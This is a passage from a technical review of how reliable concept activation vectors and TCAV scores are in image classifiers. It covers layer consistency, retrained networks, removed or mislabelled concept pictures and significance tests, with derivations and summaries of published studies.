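A "striped" CAV at one layer and a "striped" CAV at the next may not describe the same change in the network. Nicolson and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the CAVs at the two layers. The CAVs are consistent across layers if, for every input,

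$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 .$$

Pushing the earlier layer along its CAV must therefore have the same effect as pushing the later layer along its own.

The rectified linear unit, a very common step in neural networks, breaks this condition. It replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding 2 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 2, adding 2 to −1 raises it by 1, and adding 2 to −5 doesn't raise it at all, so no single $v_2$ matches all three results. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency requires $f$ to be the sum of a non-zero linear function and a function that repeats after every step of $v_1$. They consider this form unlikely in a trained network.

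To see how far real CAVs fall short, they measured the consistency error,

$$\left\lVert f(a + v_1) - (f(a) + v_2) \right\rVert ,$$

after scaling both pushes to about 1% of the typical length of the activations. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the error was smaller than with random CAVs, so the two layers do share something. A vector $v_2$ that they optimised to minimise the error did better than the ordinary CAV, but its error did not reach zero either.

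Scores can agree without exact consistency, because TCAV uses only the sign of a slope. By the chain rule, the sensitivity at the earlier layer is

$$S_1 = \nabla h_2(f(a)) \cdot \big(J(a)\, v_1\big),$$

where $h_2$ is the part of the network after the later layer and $J(a)$ is the matrix of slopes of $f$ at $a$. The earlier CAV thus acts on the later layer as $J(a)v_1$, a direction that differs from input to input, whereas the later CAV is the same for all of them. The scores agree if the two directions usually fall on the same side of the gradient (own derivation).

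Often they do. Nicolson and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 and on Elements, a synthetic collection they built. Each Elements image contains four objects with a colour, a shape and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "solid red squares". They scored agreement between layers as

$$\left| 2(p - 0.5) \right|,$$

where $p$ is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50, across 16 concepts, six classes and eight layers. If eight layers chose sides at random, the average would be 0.27 (own calculation).

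The averages don't show that layers conflicted in a sizeable minority of cases. Agreement was 0.5 or lower in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ResNet-50 cases, which means that at least two of the eight layers disagreed with the others. For "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. The negative result is the plausible one, since the class requires a square. But the classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer used, so an analyst could not have relied on accuracy to decide which score to believe. In ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at the last layer tested, while results at earlier layers suggested that these classes were not sensitive to it.

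Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, and think that different layers encode different components of a concept. This fits their visualisations, in which the CAV for "car" brought out box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars in later ones. If they are right, a majority vote among the layers makes little sense, and a score should always be reported with its layer.

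*GCAV* (2025) merges the CAVs of several layers into one vector and reports much less variation between layers. Part of this reduction is by design, since the method first trains the layers' CAVs to align with one another. Less variation doesn't show that the merged vector describes what each layer computes.

### Related concepts and position in the picture

Two collections can also give different scores because one shows the concept together with something else. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also responds to a second concept. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third the two CAVs were almost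 as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

The scores also changed. When colour and shape were independent, the class "striped triangles" had high scores only for "striped" and "triangle". When only triangles could be red, it also had a high score for "red". Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. But the high score may be partly correct, because when every red object is a triangle, a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle without this causing any errors.

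The CAVs of concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities. The CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green", so a dataset with different colours could change the meaning of "red". Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts to check that their similarities make sense.

A CAV also depends on where the concept appears in the example pictures. Many layers of an image classifier keep a grid of positions, and the length of the CAV's entries at each position shows how strongly the CAV depends on that position. When all the stripes were on the left of the example pictures, this length was large on the left and close to zero on the right. For a class that Nicolson and colleagues defined as "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left scored high, and the one for stripes on the right often did no better than a random CAV. Two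 analysts whose example pictures differ only in framing could therefore reach different conclusions.

Even when the "striped" pictures had no positional bias, each individual CAV had an uneven pattern that depended on its random examples. Averaging many CAVs removed the unevenness. Nicolson and colleagues advise plotting these lengths before trusting a score. Randomly flipping the example pictures can reduce a bias towards one side, and in the melanoma study it raised the accuracy of the CAVs for dark borders, dark corners and rulers.

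### A retrained network

Retraining a network from different random starting weights gives a network that is about as accurate but has different activations and gradients. CAVs from two such networks have to be compared by their scores rather than by cosine similarity. If the second network were an exact copy of the first with its channels in a different order, its CAVs could look unrelated to the originals, but the sensitivities would be identical because the gradients would be reordered in the same way (own derivation).

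Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, trained a network five times to detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second pieces of electrocardiograms. They kept the data and settings the same and changed only the random seed. In each network they tested three concepts at three layers, with 200 CAVs for each combination. They built these CAVs only from pieces without atrial fibrillation, so that a CAV could not simply reproduce the diagnosis. The table counts the networks in which the concept had a significant positive or negative influence on the diagnosis.

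| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing of heartbeats | 5 positive | 2 positive, 2 negative, 1 unclear | 3 positive, 2 unclear |
| Abnormal beats | 5 positive | 3 positive, 2 negative | 4 positive, 1 unclear |
| Distance to a change of rhythm | 2 positive, 3 negative | 4 negative, 1 unclear | 2 positive, 2 negative, 1 unclear |

In four of the nine combinations, different networks gave significant results in opposite directions. Jennah and colleagues count three combinations as replicating and two as inconclusive. Only two of those three meet their own rule for replication, which requires a significant result in the original network. The third, "distance to a change of rhythm" at the middle layer, had no significant result in that network.

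With 200 CAVs per combination, even an average score close to neutral can be statistically significant, so some reversals may be shifts from slightly above neutral to slightly below. At the final layer, small differences between networks may also produce large differences in the average score. Only average pooling and the classification head follow that layer, so if the head is linear, each CAV can score only 0 or 1 there.

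Jennah and colleagues studied only one architecture and 84 recordings, and they say that five networks can't show how often reversals occur. Two other papers support the general point without measuring TCAV scores. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three networks trained on the same data with different seeds ended up in three different regimes, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) describes a milder case, in which bird classifiers shared pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The concepts they learned differed somewhat, with an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for classifiers with different pretraining. Starting from the same weights probably makes concept scores easier to reproduce, but none of these studies tested this.

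The seed can also affect an explanation when the network is not retrained. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) keeps the network fixed and varies the seed of the explanation method, a sparse autoencoder, which finds concepts in the activations without being given examples. Five autoencoders with different seeds found nearly the same heavily used concepts, but their rarely used concepts differed widely.

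### When disagreement is a fault

Differences between layers or networks fall outside Martin's consistency criterion, and a difference between collections violates it only if both show the same concept.

For two collections, A and B, the analyst can compare the gap between their scores with the spread of scores from repeated draws within each. If the spread is as large as the gap, the estimate is too noisy to show any difference between the collections. If the gap is clearly larger, the collections differ in something that affects the class output. For unscaled differences of means $v_A$ and $v_B$, an input's two sensitivities differ by

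$$g \cdot (v_A - v_B).$$

The vector $v_A - v_B$ might represent the difference between cats indoors and cats outdoors. If the network responds to that difference, the two scores should differ, and each is correct for its own kind of cat (own derivation). The mistake is then to report either one as the score for "cat".

For retrained networks, the variance of the score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[T \mid M]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid M)\big],$$

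where $M$ is the network. The first part is the variance of the networks' average scores, and the second is the average variance within a network. More CAVs per network make each network's average more precise, but they can't bring the averages together. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses a design of this kind for another explanation method. It varies the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then keeps the network fixed and varies the explainer's random sample.

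Even a large difference in scores between networks may be real, because equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence. The scores alone can't show whether they do, but changing the inputs could. In the electrocardiogram study, one could make the intervals between heartbeats more irregular and see how the output for atrial fibrillation changes in each of the five networks. If the output rises in all five while their scores point in opposite directions, the scores are a poor guide to how the networks use irregular timing. If it rises in some and falls in others, the networks differ, and a method that gave all five the same score would be wrong.

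## Removing, adding and altering concept examples

Martin's second criterion, resistance to perturbation, concerns smaller changes than a new collection or a retrained network. He tested it in three ways on Inception v3, each time comparing the new CAV and its TCAV score with those the same estimator produced from the full set of 34 concept pictures.

### Leaving out one picture

The first test used "striped" and "zebra" at layer mixed6. Martin removed one of the 34 striped pictures, trained a CAV on the other 33, and recorded its cosine similarity to the original CAV and its score for 150 zebra photographs. He repeated this for each striped picture, with two kinds of SVM, with logistic regression and with the difference of means.

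The difference of means changed least, in both its cosine similarities, most of which were about 0.999, and its scores. Logistic regression also changed less than either SVM. In the SVM that Martin fitted without random steps, 14 of the 34 removals did not affect the CAV at all, while the other 20 could.

This pattern follows from how an SVM works. Its CAV, before scaling, is a weighted sum of the training points,

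$$w = \sum_i u_i\, y_i\, a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation list of picture $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for concept examples and −1 for random ones, and $u_i \ge 0$ is a weight that the fitting determines. A picture that lies well on its own side of the boundary gets a weight of zero. Pictures with a positive weight lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side, and they are the support vectors. Removing a picture with zero weight takes nothing out of the sum, and the old boundary is still the best one for the remaining pictures. Removing a support vector forces the SVM to find a new boundary. In Martin's test, 20 of the 34 striped pictures were support vectors.

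An invented example shows how far one support vector can turn the CAV. Suppose all random pictures lie at (0, 0) and four striped pictures lie at (2, 0), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). The widest margin runs between (0, 0) and the nearest striped picture, (2, 0), so the SVM's CAV is (1, 0). If (2, 0) is removed, the nearest striped picture is (3, 3) and the CAV turns by 45 degrees. Removing (4, 4) or (5, 5) instead does not change the CAV. A CAV computed as the difference of means turns by about 4 degrees if (2, 0) is removed and by about 3 degrees if (5, 5) is removed (own calculations).

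For $n$ concept pictures with mean $\hat\mu_C$, removing picture $x_i$ shifts the mean by

$$\frac{\hat\mu_C - x_i}{n-1}.$$

The part of this shift perpendicular to the CAV rotates it, while the rest only changes its length. Consistent with this, Martin found in synthetic two-dimensional data that the most influential point for the difference of means was far from the mean, but not the farthest.

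A cosine similarity of 0.999 sounds impressive, but the test is easy to pass. Suppose the 34 "concept" pictures were themselves random images, so that the CAV meant nothing. The CAV before and after the removal would still share 33 concept pictures and all 33 random ones. If activations vary in many directions, the cosine similarity between the two difference-of-means CAVs is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/n + 1/m}{1/n' + 1/m}},$$

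where $m$ is the number of random pictures and $n'$ the number of concept pictures left (own derivation). For $n = 34$, $m = 33$ and $n' = 33$ this gives 0.993. The striped CAV did better than that, turning by less than 3 degrees instead of 7, but a CAV without any concept would also have looked very stable.

### Leaving out ten, twenty or thirty

Martin then removed 10, 20 or 30 of the 34 training pictures at random, 50 times for each number. He used only logistic regression and the difference of means, which had done best in the first test, and moved to layer mixed8. The lowest cosine similarity was about 0.75 for "striped" and "zebra" and about 0.6 for "grassland" and "lion", where the scores also varied more. Even with four pictures left, the zebra scores stayed in what he calls a relatively narrow range.

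The next table shows how severe these removals are. The third column gives the typical distance that the mean of the striped pictures moves, calculated from their average distance to their mean at mixed8, which is 75.3. The last column gives the result of the formula above for a CAV without a concept (own calculations).

| Pictures removed | Pictures left | Typical shift of the mean | Cosine similarity without a concept |
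|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 24 | 8.3 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 14 | 15.4 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 4 | 35.4 | 0.46 |

Replacing all 34 pictures with new ones from the same source would typically move the mean by 18.3, about as far as removing 23 of them. Martin's largest removals therefore disturb the CAV more than replacing every picture would, and are a much harder test than the first. The comparison with a meaningless CAV is also more favourable here, since even the worst cases, 0.75 and 0.6, were well above 0.46.

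Martin suspected that "grassland" did worse because its pictures vary more, though he allowed for other causes. His distances support this explanation, since grassland pictures lay 1.31 times as far from their mean as striped ones did from theirs, so removing pictures should shift the mean 1.31 times as far. If both concepts were equally far from the random images, a lowest cosine similarity of 0.75 for "striped" would correspond to 0.65 for "grassland" (own calculation), and the greater variety would explain about two-thirds of the gap.

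Martin concluded from this test that as few as four pictures can give a meaningful CAV, though he said he did not recommend using so few. Four pictures are enough to produce a CAV that resembles the one from the full set of 34, but 34 may also be too few. *FastCAV* recommends at least 60 examples per concept, because classifier accuracy stayed high with more than 60 in all three networks tested.

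### The typical removal and the worst one

The first test covers every possible removal of one picture, but the second covers only 50 of the roughly 131 million ways to remove 10 pictures from 34. If the score stays within some limit in all 50 of Martin's trials, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the possible groups would break that limit, though this could still be more than seven million groups (own calculations).

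The evidence an analyst needs depends on why pictures are missing. If they are missing by chance, the analyst needs to know the effect of a typical removal. But pictures are often missing for a reason, such as when a search engine returns no drawings or a colleague rejects every picture with an animal in it. The missing pictures then have something in common, so the effects of removing them can add up in the CAV instead of cancelling.

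Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the small group of observations whose removal would most change a conclusion in economics. Testing every way to remove four of 400 observations would take over a billion analyses, or 33 years at one second each, so they estimate how much each observation contributes to the result, remove the ones that contribute most, and rerun the analysis once.

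Broderick and colleagues found that removing one of the 16,500 observations in a study of microcredit in Mexico changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profits. Other results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed. Standard errors, which describe how much a result varies by chance, did not indicate which results were fragile. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution when applying fragile results to slightly different populations, but they don't recommend discarding them.

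For the difference of means, an analyst can find the worst removal for one class input exactly. The input's sensitivity is positive when the average of $g \cdot x_i$ over the concept pictures exceeds the average of $g \cdot z_j$ over the random ones, where $g$ is the input's gradient and $x_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations of single pictures. If 10 concept pictures are to be removed, removing those with the largest $g \cdot x_i$ lowers the sensitivity most, and finding them requires only sorting the 34 values of $g \cdot x_i$ (own derivation).

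If these numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, removing 10 pictures at random typically moves their average by 0.11$s$, and the largest downward move in 50 random trials is about 0.25$s$. The worst removal moves it by about 0.47$s$, nearly twice the largest random move (own calculations). The 150 zebra photographs have different gradients, so the worst pictures to remove can differ between photographs. But an analyst can sort the concept pictures by the average gradient, remove the top 10 and recompute the score. The worst case is at least as bad as this result.

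Altering concept pictures, like removing them, can lead to a bad case. Brown and Kvinge (2021) show in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that deliberately crafted changes to the pictures can change the result.

### Adding random pictures

Martin's third test simulated a careless analyst by adding random images to the 34 striped ones as if they showed stripes, 10 in one series and 50 in another. He repeated each series 25 times at mixed6 with the same four estimators. The difference of means again gave the steadiest scores and the CAVs closest to the original. Across all estimators, the scores tended to fall towards 0.51, the average for random CAVs at that layer, especially with 50 added images, when the random images outnumbered the striped ones.

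He noticed in a two-dimensional projection that the added images seemed to change the length of the difference of means and hardly its direction. A short derivation shows why. Let $\mu_C$ be the true mean of the striped pictures and $\mu_R$ that of the random ones. If the analyst adds $r$ random images to $n$ striped ones, the expected mean of the enlarged set is a weighted average of the two, and subtracting $\mu_R$ gives

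$$\frac{n\mu_C + r\mu_R}{n+r} - \mu_R = \frac{n}{n+r}\,(\mu_C - \mu_R).$$

The expected vector keeps its direction but becomes shorter. Adding 10 random images to 34 striped ones reduces its length to 0.77 of the original, and adding 50 reduces it to 0.40 (own derivation). The shortening alone doesn't change the TCAV score, which doesn't depend on the CAV's length.

The scores still fell because the errors in the means did not shrink as the vector got shorter. Given the distances Martin measured at mixed8, the variance of these errors relative to the vector's squared length grows 1.7-fold with 10 added images and 5.4-fold with 50, so chance has more influence on the vector's direction. With 50 added images, about three-quarters of the variance comes from the 33 random images that the concept images are compared with, so a larger random set would help here too (own calculations).

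The same reasoning covers mistakes on both sides. If a share $q_C$ of the concept set consists of random pictures and a share $q_R$ of the random set shows the concept, the expected vector is

$$(1 - q_C - q_R)\,(\mu_C - \mu_R),$$

and it keeps its direction as long as the two shares add up to less than 1 (own derivation). Martin was therefore right not to worry about a few striped pictures among his random images, at least for the difference of means.

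van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a general version of this for classifiers. They assume that every label has the same probability, below one half, of being wrong. With unlimited data, the classifier behind the difference of means then performs as well as it would with correct labels. Linear SVMs and logistic regression have no such guarantee. van Rooyen and colleagues cite an example by Long and Servedio in which any amount of this noise reduces them to random guessing, although a flat boundary separates the correctly labelled classes perfectly.

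That example shows what can happen, but an ordinary SVM won't necessarily fail. van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that a strong enough penalty on large weights turns an SVM into the difference of means, which makes it equally resistant. With a weak penalty, in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, an SVM can nearly always find a boundary that puts all 84 "striped" pictures on one side, including the 50 wrong ones, but only by using accidental features of those 50 (own reasoning). *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports a similar weakness even without wrong labels. In a network trained on three image collections, SVM-based CAVs separated the examples better, but the difference of means was closer to the concept's true direction, because the SVM also picked up noisy neurons.

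### Wrong pictures with something in common

The derivation depends on the wrong pictures coming from the same distribution as the random ones. An analyst's real mistakes are seldom so varied. A search for "striped" might return many pictures of plain grassland because zebras live there. Suppose such pictures make up a share $q$ of the concept set and have the mean $\mu_Q$. The expected vector is then

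$$(1-q)(\mu_C - \mu_R) + q(\mu_Q - \mu_R).$$

The second term pulls the CAV towards grassland. If the two differences are at right angles and equally long, the cosine similarity between this vector and the correct one is

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{(1-q)^2 + q^2}}.$$

The table also covers wrong pictures whose mean is three times as far from the random mean as that of the striped pictures (own calculations).

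| Share of wrong pictures | Drawn like the random examples | Shared feature, same distance | Shared feature, three times the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Martin's third test therefore covers only the mildest kind of error. The difference of means is not especially robust to the other kinds, and pictures far from the rest can change its direction the most.

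A cosine similarity of 0.97 can still hide a change in the score. Before scaling, an input's sensitivity to the contaminated CAV is

$$S' = (1-q)\,S_C + q\,S_Q,$$

where $S_C$ is its sensitivity to stripes and $S_Q$ its sensitivity to grassland. If a zebra photograph has $S_C = 0.1$ and $S_Q = -0.5$, a 20% share of grassland pictures gives $S' = 0.08 - 0.10 = -0.02$, and the photograph changes its vote (own calculation).

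Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on language models in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They used steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These vectors are also differences of means, here between answers that show a behaviour, such as seeking power, and answers that do not. The researchers used 800 pairs of answers for each of six behaviours and three models, and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in three ways.

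- They replaced answers with strings of random characters. This shortened the vector, hardly turned it and had little effect on steering.
- They swapped the two answers in a pair. This also shortened the vector far more than it turned it, and for most behaviours steering became clearly weaker once the share passed 20%.
- They replaced pairs with pairs for another behaviour. This turned the vector towards that behaviour, and often made the model show more of it.

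The formulas above predict this pattern. With 40% corruption, random strings on both sides should leave 0.6 of the vector's length and swapped pairs 0.2, both without changing its direction (own calculations). A shorter vector weakens steering but doesn't affect TCAV, so swapped labels should damage a concept score less than they damaged steering here. Replacement with another behaviour corresponds to the grassland pictures, and its effect would carry over to TCAV. Anderson and colleagues found steering mostly robust when they corrupted no more than 10–20% of the data. An analyst with 34 pictures should expect less robustness, because averaging over 800 pairs removes far more of the noise.

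They also tried to repair the vectors by replacing the ordinary mean with robust ones. A method by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to points far from the centre, brought steering close to its uncorrupted level in most tests. Three other robust methods did little better than the ordinary mean, and some often found no outliers. When the two behaviours had similar vectors, even the Lee-Valiant method could mistakenly reduce the weight of correct examples.

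*ConEx* (2026), a method for marking the parts of a picture that matter to a prediction, uses the difference of means, citing Martin's finding that it resists perturbations better than an SVM. But its concept examples are automatically discovered regions of pictures, and its contrast examples are regions that show other concepts. If the regions for "wheel" regularly include some road, the errors share a feature. Martin's test used random images, so it provides little evidence about such errors.

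Concept bottleneck models predict concepts first and then derive the class from them, so wrong concept labels affect the network itself. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tests such models with label noise that is more realistic than evenly spread mistakes. It uses bird photographs for which annotators rated how sure they were of each label, and applies noise with a probability of 0.1 to the surest labels, 0.2 to the next group, and so on. With this noise, a standard model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, and one trained with a different objective classified 79.3% correctly. An analyst could corrupt the examples for a CAV in the same way, so that the most doubtful pictures are the most likely to be wrong.

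### One unusual but correct picture

Resistance to an unusual picture is a drawback when that picture represents the concept correctly and the others represent it too narrowly. At layer mixed9, one of Martin's SVMs classified only 44 of 150 zebra photographs as striped. He suspected that it had learned too narrow a concept of stripes, because the pattern filled the whole frame in most of his concept pictures. He then added one zebra photograph, with stripes only in the centre, to the concept set. The retrained SVM classified 136 of the 150 as striped, and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

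Martin suggested that an analyst could deliberately use an SVM's sensitivity to outliers to steer a CAV towards the intended concept. With the difference of means, the added photograph would have had a weight of 1/35, so the analyst would have needed many more like it. The score changed by about ten photographs out of 150, much less than the classification did. The score depends only on the boundary's direction, so moving the boundary without turning it can change how many photographs count as striped without changing the score.

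### Altering the pictures themselves

An analyst can also keep every picture but alter it slightly. Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial TCAV* to make CAVs steadier. They changed the pixels of both the concept examples and the random examples so that the network became more confident in its prediction for each one. This was meant to make the two sets of activations easier to separate. They then averaged ten linear classifiers, each trained with different random examples, to get one CAV.

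They used each CAV to search for test pictures and recorded its recall, the percentage of the relevant pictures it found, rather than TCAV scores. The CAV for "fins", for example, was supposed to find sharks. The table gives the average recall over 50 random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column is the ordinary standard deviation divided by √10, which is roughly what one would expect from averaging ten classifiers alone (own calculation).

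| Network and concept | Ordinary CAV | Altered pictures, ten classifiers | Expected standard deviation from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18.4 (11.1) | 76.8 (3.4) | 3.5 |
| VGG16, tail | 51.9 (20.9) | 80.6 (6.4) | 6.6 |
| VGG16, fur | 42.9 (10.6) | 56.4 (4.0) | 3.3 |
| ResNet18, fins | 43.9 (19.3) | 62.3 (6.0) | 6.1 |
| ResNet18, tail | 67.3 (14.8) | 77.1 (4.2) | 4.7 |
| ResNet18, fur | 56.1 (17.9) | 71.8 (4.6) | 5.7 |
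| AlexNet, fins | 36.9 (22.2) | 64.7 (11.0) | 7.0 |
| AlexNet, tail | 41.8 (14.6) | 60.1 (5.2) | 4.6 |

The table leaves out "fur" for AlexNet because the published figures are identical to those for VGG16, which suggests a copying error.

Recall became much steadier, but in most rows averaging alone would produce about the same improvement. Soni and colleagues describe averaging only for their own method, so the comparison doesn't show whether altering the pictures helped make recall steadier. Averaging may also account for part of the higher recall.

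The alterations could also bias a concept score. If the network recognises a picture of a fin as a shark, altering the picture to make the network more confident raises the output for "shark". The CAV for "fins" may then partly point in a direction that raises that output, and more shark pictures would have a positive sensitivity to it, whether or not the network relies on fins (own reasoning). To separate these effects, one could average ten CAVs from unaltered pictures and compare their recall and TCAV scores with those of the CAVs from altered pictures.

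## What a stable concept score does not show

The most stable scores in Martin's appendix come from mixed10, the last layer he tested. "Striped" scored 1.00 for "zebra" there in all 25 runs, with every estimator. At the same layer, the zebra scores of his ten random CAVs averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.498. Ten scores with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.514, so nearly all of them must have been close to 0 or 1. About six of the ten meaningless CAVs therefore scored about as high as "striped" (own calculation).

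### Scores that chance alone can produce

The table compares zebra scores for two concepts with those of random CAVs, with standard deviations in brackets. The concept scores come from the difference of means with 500 random images. The random CAVs come from the default SVM.

| Layer | "Striped" | "Dotted" | Random CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4 | 0.59 (0.015) | 0.43 (0.013) | 0.51 (0.068) |
| mixed6 | 0.87 (0.011) | 0.31 (0.016) | 0.51 (0.107) |
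| mixed8 | 0.73 (0.020) | 0.18 (0.016) | 0.57 (0.209) |
| mixed9 | 0.55 (0.051) | 0.08 (0.026) | 0.56 (0.322) |
| mixed10 | 1.00 (0.000) | 0.98 (0.012) | 0.61 (0.498) |

Only the "striped" score at mixed6 lies more than two standard deviations from the average score of the random CAVs (own calculation). The comparison is imperfect because the estimators differ, but a random CAV points in an arbitrary direction whichever estimator produces it.

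Kim and colleagues guard against chance with a t-test. In the version Martin describes, it compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs. A standard form is

$$t = \frac{\bar T_C - \bar T_0}{\sqrt{s_C^2/r_C + s_0^2/r_0}},$$

where $\bar T_C$ is the average score over $r_C$ runs with the concept, $\bar T_0$ the average over $r_0$ random CAVs, and $s_C$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations. For "striped" at mixed10, Martin's figures give $t = 2.5$ and a p-value of about 0.035, which passes the usual 5% threshold. With 100 random CAVs and the same averages, $t$ would be 7.8 (own calculations). The striped score would still be one that most random CAVs reach.

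An analyst usually wants to know how often a meaningless set of concept pictures would produce a score this far from neutral. They can't find this out by doing more runs, because every run reuses the same concept pictures.

Suppose an analyst's 50 "concept" pictures are really random images. They will differ slightly from other random images by accident, and the same accident recurs in every run. At a layer where all class inputs vote together, the average difference-of-means score over very many runs is

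$$\Phi\left(Z\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of concept pictures, $m$ the number of random images in each run, and $Z$ a standard normal variable that the choice of concept pictures fixes once and for all. For $m = n$, this average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is almost never exactly 0.5. A t-test against 0.5 at the 5% level would then accept about 36% of meaningless concepts after 10 runs, 81% after 100 and 91% after 500 (own derivation).

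Larger random sets make scores more consistent, but they also give more meaningless concepts extreme scores. With equal numbers of random and concept images ($m = n$), the long-run average score is below 0.05 or above 0.95 for 10% of meaningless concepts. With ten times as many random images as concept images, this rises to 60% (own calculation). The effect should be weaker at earlier layers, where the sign of a concept's effect varies more between inputs.

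Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured how often the t-test gives false positives. They tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on concepts and classes that seemed unrelated (textures for "great white shark" and colours for "apron"). The concept was significant in 100% of cases, even after a correction for the number of tests.

They replaced it with a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the labels of the concept examples and the contrast examples, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels, and computes its score. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the concept's. Shuffling changes both sets of pictures, so the test also accounts for chance features of the concept set. The test's false positive rate was 5% for colours and 13% for textures, and fell to 0% for both after the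 correction.

These rates depend on the assumption that the network ignores colour when it recognises an apron, which Pfau and colleagues judged by intuition. A test that rejects almost every concept will also produce few false positives. At mixed10, where nearly every random CAV scores close to 0 or 1, a permutation test would probably reject "striped" as well (own reasoning). That would be a reasonable result for the score at that layer, but it would not show that the network ignores stripes.

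### Different concepts with the same score

At mixed6, the scores of 0.87 for "striped" and 0.31 for "dotted" clearly separate the two textures. At mixed10, the scores differ by 0.02, equivalent to three of the 150 photographs. Both scores vary so little that this difference would still be highly significant in a t-test over 25 runs (own calculation).

The less consistent estimators made the problem easier to notice here. With the default SVM, "dotted" averaged 0.90 at mixed10 with a standard deviation of 0.274, so at least one run must have scored far lower. With the difference of means and 50 random images, it averaged 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.006, so an analyst who chose that estimator for its consistency would see no sign of a problem.

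A steady score doesn't require a relevant concept. With the difference of means, an input's long-run sensitivity is, before scaling,

$$g \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_R),$$

where $g$ is the input's gradient and $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the true means of the concept and random examples. If the concept pictures differ clearly from the random ones, this number is nearly always positive or negative, and with enough examples every run finds the same sign. The concept's direction need only have some slight overlap with the gradient. At layers where all inputs share one gradient, every clearly defined concept then ends up with a score of exactly 0 or 1 (own derivation).

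An analyst can test whether a stable score depends on the concept or the class by replacing either one with something else. In Martin's test at the mixed10 layer, substituting dotted pictures or noise images did not change the score, so the score at that layer provides little information about stripes or zebras.

### A steady CAV for the wrong thing

Where the score does distinguish between concepts, the CAV may still represent something that merely accompanies the intended one. Suppose 90% of an analyst's car pictures show a road, compared with 20% of the random pictures. If cars and roads each add a fixed vector to the activations, $c$ and $b$, the expected difference of means is

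$$c + (0.9 - 0.2)\,b = c + 0.7\,b.$$

More pictures of the same kind bring the CAV closer to this mixture. A class that depends only on roads could then get a high and very stable score for "car" (own derivation).

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for such mixtures in a late layer of ResNet-50, using 148 kinds of object. For each kind, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 pictures that the classifier wrongly labelled as containing the object, and trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from other pictures that also lacked the object.

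It still recognised the object in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. The two CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a CAV represents the intended object. But the experiment probably overstates how much the ordinary CAV relies on surroundings, because the ordinary classifier chose the false positives, and that choice passed information about the object to the second classifier. Even if the ordinary CAV had captured only car-like shapes, its false positives would share those shapes, and the second CAV would resemble it (own reasoning). The content of the false positives matters more. For "car", they tended to show roads and buildings, and for "building", sky seemed important.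 For "dog", the important features seemed to be those of living animals, which are closer to the concept itself.

#### Measuring what the CAV responds to

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure in addition to ordinary accuracy.

- Hard accuracy is the classifier's accuracy after the analyst has replaced the background of every test picture with a random one. A classifier that relies on pasture to find horses should fail on a horse in front of something else.
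- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the CAV reacts to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background.

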